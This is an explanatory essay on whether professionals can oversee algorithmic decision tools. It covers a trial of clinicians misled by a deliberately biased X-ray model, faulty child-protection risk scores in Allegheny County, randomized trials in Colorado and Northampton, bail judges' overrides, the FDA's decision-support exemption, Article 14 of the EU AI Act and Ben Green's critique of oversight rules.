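In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the model is wrong. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination findings, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

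For some patients, the clinicians also saw a model's diagnosis. Half the time the model was a normal one, and half the time it was one the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
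|---|---|
| Normal model's answer | +2.9 |
| Normal model's answer and explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model's answer | −11.3 |
| Biased model's answer and explanation | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11 points. Adding explanations reduced that loss by about two points, a difference that could easily be chance. The clinicians had been more accurate before the model advised them, so they had enough information to do better. Some of the explanations should also have made them suspicious, because they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

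This is strong evidence against relying on heat maps to protect patients from a biased model, but it does not test inspectable models, because the highlights were post-hoc explanations. They showed which parts of the image affected the diagnosis, but not which features of those parts mattered or how they changed it. A clinician who saw a highlighted bone would have to work out that the network was using bone density, that bone density reflects age, and that the network was therefore counting old age as evidence of disease. An additive model with age as an input would show that effect as a number or a curve.

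Clinicians might not act on the number. In the apartment experiments, people who could read the exact weight on bathrooms did not correct the price any better than people who could not. A fair test would repeat the trial with an additive model containing the same bias and show its calculation to half the clinicians.

### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20. Two models estimate the chance that authorities will later remove a child from home and the chance that someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the report. If the removal score is 18 or more, the worker can skip the investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

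Some of these scores were wrong because a software fault sometimes made database queries return zeros in place of real information about a family. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. The errors were usually small, but they provided a rare record of how professionals respond to real miscalculations.

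The tool did not show the workers the reasons for a score or the values used to calculate it. But the workers had heard the call, which the models had no access to, and they could look up the family's correct records themselves. They had also learned to do the job before the score was introduced.

They often did not follow the wrong scores. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because among the families investigated, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the rest.

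Workers may not have spotted the fault. A worker who had read about a family's five earlier reports could decide to investigate without suspecting that the model had counted none. The score was based on incorrect data, but the worker had the correct facts from another source. That is a much easier situation than the asthma problem in the pneumonia project, where the records themselves were misleading.

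Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the fault was also not random, since a family's data partly predicted whether its score would be wrong. Families with scores that were too low may therefore have differed from others in ways that any caller would have made obvious. Their odds of being investigated were about 1.7 times as high as those of other families, even those with the same true score. Once investigated, their odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened were about 2.8 times as high. The workers were evidently responding to real danger, some of which even the correct score would have missed.

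The follow-up also changes the interpretation of cases in which the tool wrongly required a supervisor's approval. In 2020 the researchers noted that workers investigated 57% of these cases, against 66% of all cases with the requirement, and took this as a sign that workers could recognise a false alarm. But testing whether false alarms mislead workers requires a comparison with similar cases that had no alarm. In that comparison, the false requirement seemed to multiply the odds of an investigation by about 2.4, and these investigations led to services less often. There were only 41 such cases, and the result missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance. It still suggests that workers are less able to resist a wrong number when disagreeing with it takes extra effort.

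De-Arteaga and colleagues think that seeing the inputs could have made the workers' decisions better or worse. A worker who saw "earlier reports: 0" next to a thick file might have discovered the fault in the first week. But workers might also have trusted the neat summary, stopped opening the files, and missed more children in danger.

Both outcomes are plausible, so the county could compromise by showing the inputs to a few people assigned to check them against the original records, while hotline workers continue to read the files for themselves. Because the fault was in the data, a spot check of 50 families would probably have found it.

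### Randomized trials of a risk score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in a large Colorado county. The trial measured whether children were safer, which the hotline study could not show. Teams of about five social workers meet each morning to decide which of the latest reports to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the teams could consult a risk score for about half of the 4,681 children in the trial, chosen at random.

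The model was a logistic regression that predicted whether authorities would place a child in foster care within two years. People can often read this type of model, but they could not read this one because it drew on several hundred possible inputs and the developers had agreed with the county not to disclose which ones it used. The teams saw a score from 1 to 20 with no reasons. They knew what sort of information the model used, mainly the family's past contact with child protection, and what it left out.

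The most important information the score left out was the new allegation itself. The team had heard it read aloud, along with any criminal records and what colleagues remembered about the family. In training, the county had discussed examples with workers in which the allegation should decide the matter, in effect teaching them to check every allegation for a reason to override the score. State law requires an investigation of a clear report of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score. Conversely, a child with a long history and a high score should not be investigated over something that is not legally abuse or neglect.

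With the score available, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 166 to 132 per 1,000 children. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the score had no effect. The researchers' preferred measure, an index combining injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a corresponding probability of 4.6%. They had chosen the six components in advance but not how to combine them, so the evidence is only suggestive. It is stronger because all six components moved in the same direction and the fall did not appear among children whose score was temporarily unavailable.

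The teams achieved this by choosing differently among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Their meeting notes suggest this may be because, when the score was available, they talked more about things it did not cover, such as who was living in the home and what had changed since the last report. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation.

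If that is right, a model can help people use their private information even when they cannot see how it calculates its score, provided they know what it covers. The trial does not show whether giving reasons for the score would have helped more. Reasons might have shown a team that a high score came from reports about an adult who had since moved out, but they might also have drawn the discussion back to the history that the score was meant to summarise.

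Grimon and Mills also conclude that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They had to estimate this, because letting an algorithm decide would have been neither legal nor practical. The comparison with teams who had no score is much more reliable because it comes from random assignment.

A second trial supports the general finding but suggests that a score can help in a different way. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) followed 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score alongside the usual case records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. In the Colorado trial, the score did not lead teams to act more often on high-risk children, and later reports did not fall significantly. So a score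 can improve decisions both when staff act on it and when it mainly redirects their attention. Neither trial found that the score widened racial disparities, although only about 4% of the children in the Colorado trial were Black.

### Judges who override bail recommendations

American judges who set bail often receive an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release a defendant before trial. They may override it, and they can consider the details of the case and the defendant. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked whether judges in one large city made better decisions by overriding the recommendation.

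Suppose a judge and the algorithm would each release 80 of 100 defendants. If 16 of the judge's 80 miss court or commit a crime, and only 12 of the algorithm's 80 would have done so, the judge's overrides made the decisions worse. But no one can observe what defendants who stayed in jail would have done if released. To get around this, Angelova and colleagues rely on the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. A strict judge's defendants therefore resemble a lenient judge's, and because the lenient judge released more of them, more of their outcomes are known.

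The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some evidence suggests that they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to dramatic events.

The judges had the same formal power and similar kinds of extra information, so evidently a professional can have both and still not improve on a model by overriding it. The result also suggests that a court could improve overrides without changing the display, by telling judges how their past overrides turned out or by requiring a second opinion from those whose overrides usually fail. The study does not test whether judges would override more wisely if they could see how the algorithm reached its recommendation.

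Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone against advice may be blamed if that person commits a crime, while a judge who followed advice can point to it. Showing the calculation would not change that incentive, just as it would not have removed the need for a supervisor's signature in Allegheny County.

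### The American rule on software a doctor can review

Legislators have written the idea of a person checking a model into law. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises professionals. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the software must meet four conditions:

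1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

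Software that fails the test can still be legal, but its maker has to follow the rules for medical devices, which often means the FDA reviews the product before it goes on sale.

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* replaced a stricter 2022 version in January 2026. For the fourth condition, it recommends that the maker describe in plain language who the software is for, which inputs it needs, roughly how its method works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in testing. The software should also alert the professional to missing or unusual patient data. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the professional would have too little time for review. The 2026 version is less strict about software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is medically appropriate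 and the software meets the other conditions.

The test does not separate inspectable models from opaque ones very well. The EEG network analyses a signal, so it fails the first condition no matter how readable its last steps are. The 2HELPS2B seizure score is more likely to pass because a doctor reads the EEG and enters the findings, but it could fail if doctors used it for urgent decisions.

A model can also satisfy the fourth condition even if no one can follow its calculation. Suppose a company sold the pneumonia model with the asthma pattern still in it. The company could truthfully list asthma among the inputs, describe the patients and the method, and report an excellent AUC. None of this would reveal that the model lowers its risk estimate for patients with asthma. The weight or curve for asthma would reveal it, but the guidance does not call for either.

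### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software for the emergency triage of patients, some tools for police and courts, and many medical devices that contain AI. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

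- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

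In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone these duties in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. This moves the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as triage and courts, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires more than the American exemption because it covers the person's understanding and powers as well as the information supplied. It does not require an inspectable model, so a provider could argue that a black box with good instructions, a warning about automation bias and an override button meets every item on the list. The word "effectively" could be read more strictly, as requiring the provider to show that people actually catch errors, but the article sets no test or success rate for this.

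### Whether the law can count on people to catch errors

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that such rules wrongly assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some forbid fully automatic decisions, some require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some require that the human contribution be meaningful. According to Green, all of them make this assumption, but most of the research shows that people cannot reliably tell good advice from bad.

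Green's second objection is that this makes the policies harmful as well as useless. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, so a rule meant to protect the public makes it easier to introduce tools that nobody should use. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame, although the agency chose the algorithm and the developer built it.

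The clinicians who followed the biased X-ray model fit this criticism well. They could disagree with the model, had evidence for doing so and were given an explanation of its answer, but this made little difference. Most of the bail judges fit it too, although they made the opposite mistake of overriding advice that was better than their own judgement. Making people aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, would not help those judges and might encourage more bad overrides.

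The best reply, from De-Arteaga and colleagues, is that if Allegheny County had let the score decide automatically, the software fault would have left children in danger without an investigation. Workers prevented some of those errors. Fogliato and colleagues add that people also reduced a disparity. If the county had used the score alone to choose the same number of reports to investigate, it would have investigated 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the others. With people deciding, the figures were 62% and 53%. Any software can fail in ways its developers did not foresee, and a person with separate access to the facts is a safeguard that the algorithm cannot provide.

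The reply shows that people sometimes catch errors, but not that a law can rely on them to do so. Conditions in Allegheny County were favourable because the workers had information from outside the model, long experience of deciding without it and, in most cases, no penalty for disagreeing with it. A doctor under time pressure who reads the same X-ray as the model has no such extra information, and may have little experience of deciding without the model or little freedom to disagree with it. Legislators could write some of these conditions into the rules, for example by requiring that staff keep access to the original records.

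Green proposes that an agency justify the whole arrangement before using it, not that people be removed from decisions. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review that case. The trial in Colorado comes close to supplying the evidence about oversight, because it compared what happened to children with and without the score while real teams made the decisions. It required 17 months, several thousand children and access to statewide hospital records, which many agencies could not manage alone. An override button and a paragraph about automation bias are not evidence that people can oversee a tool, though a regulator could reasonably accept a smaller test when the tool's risks are modest.
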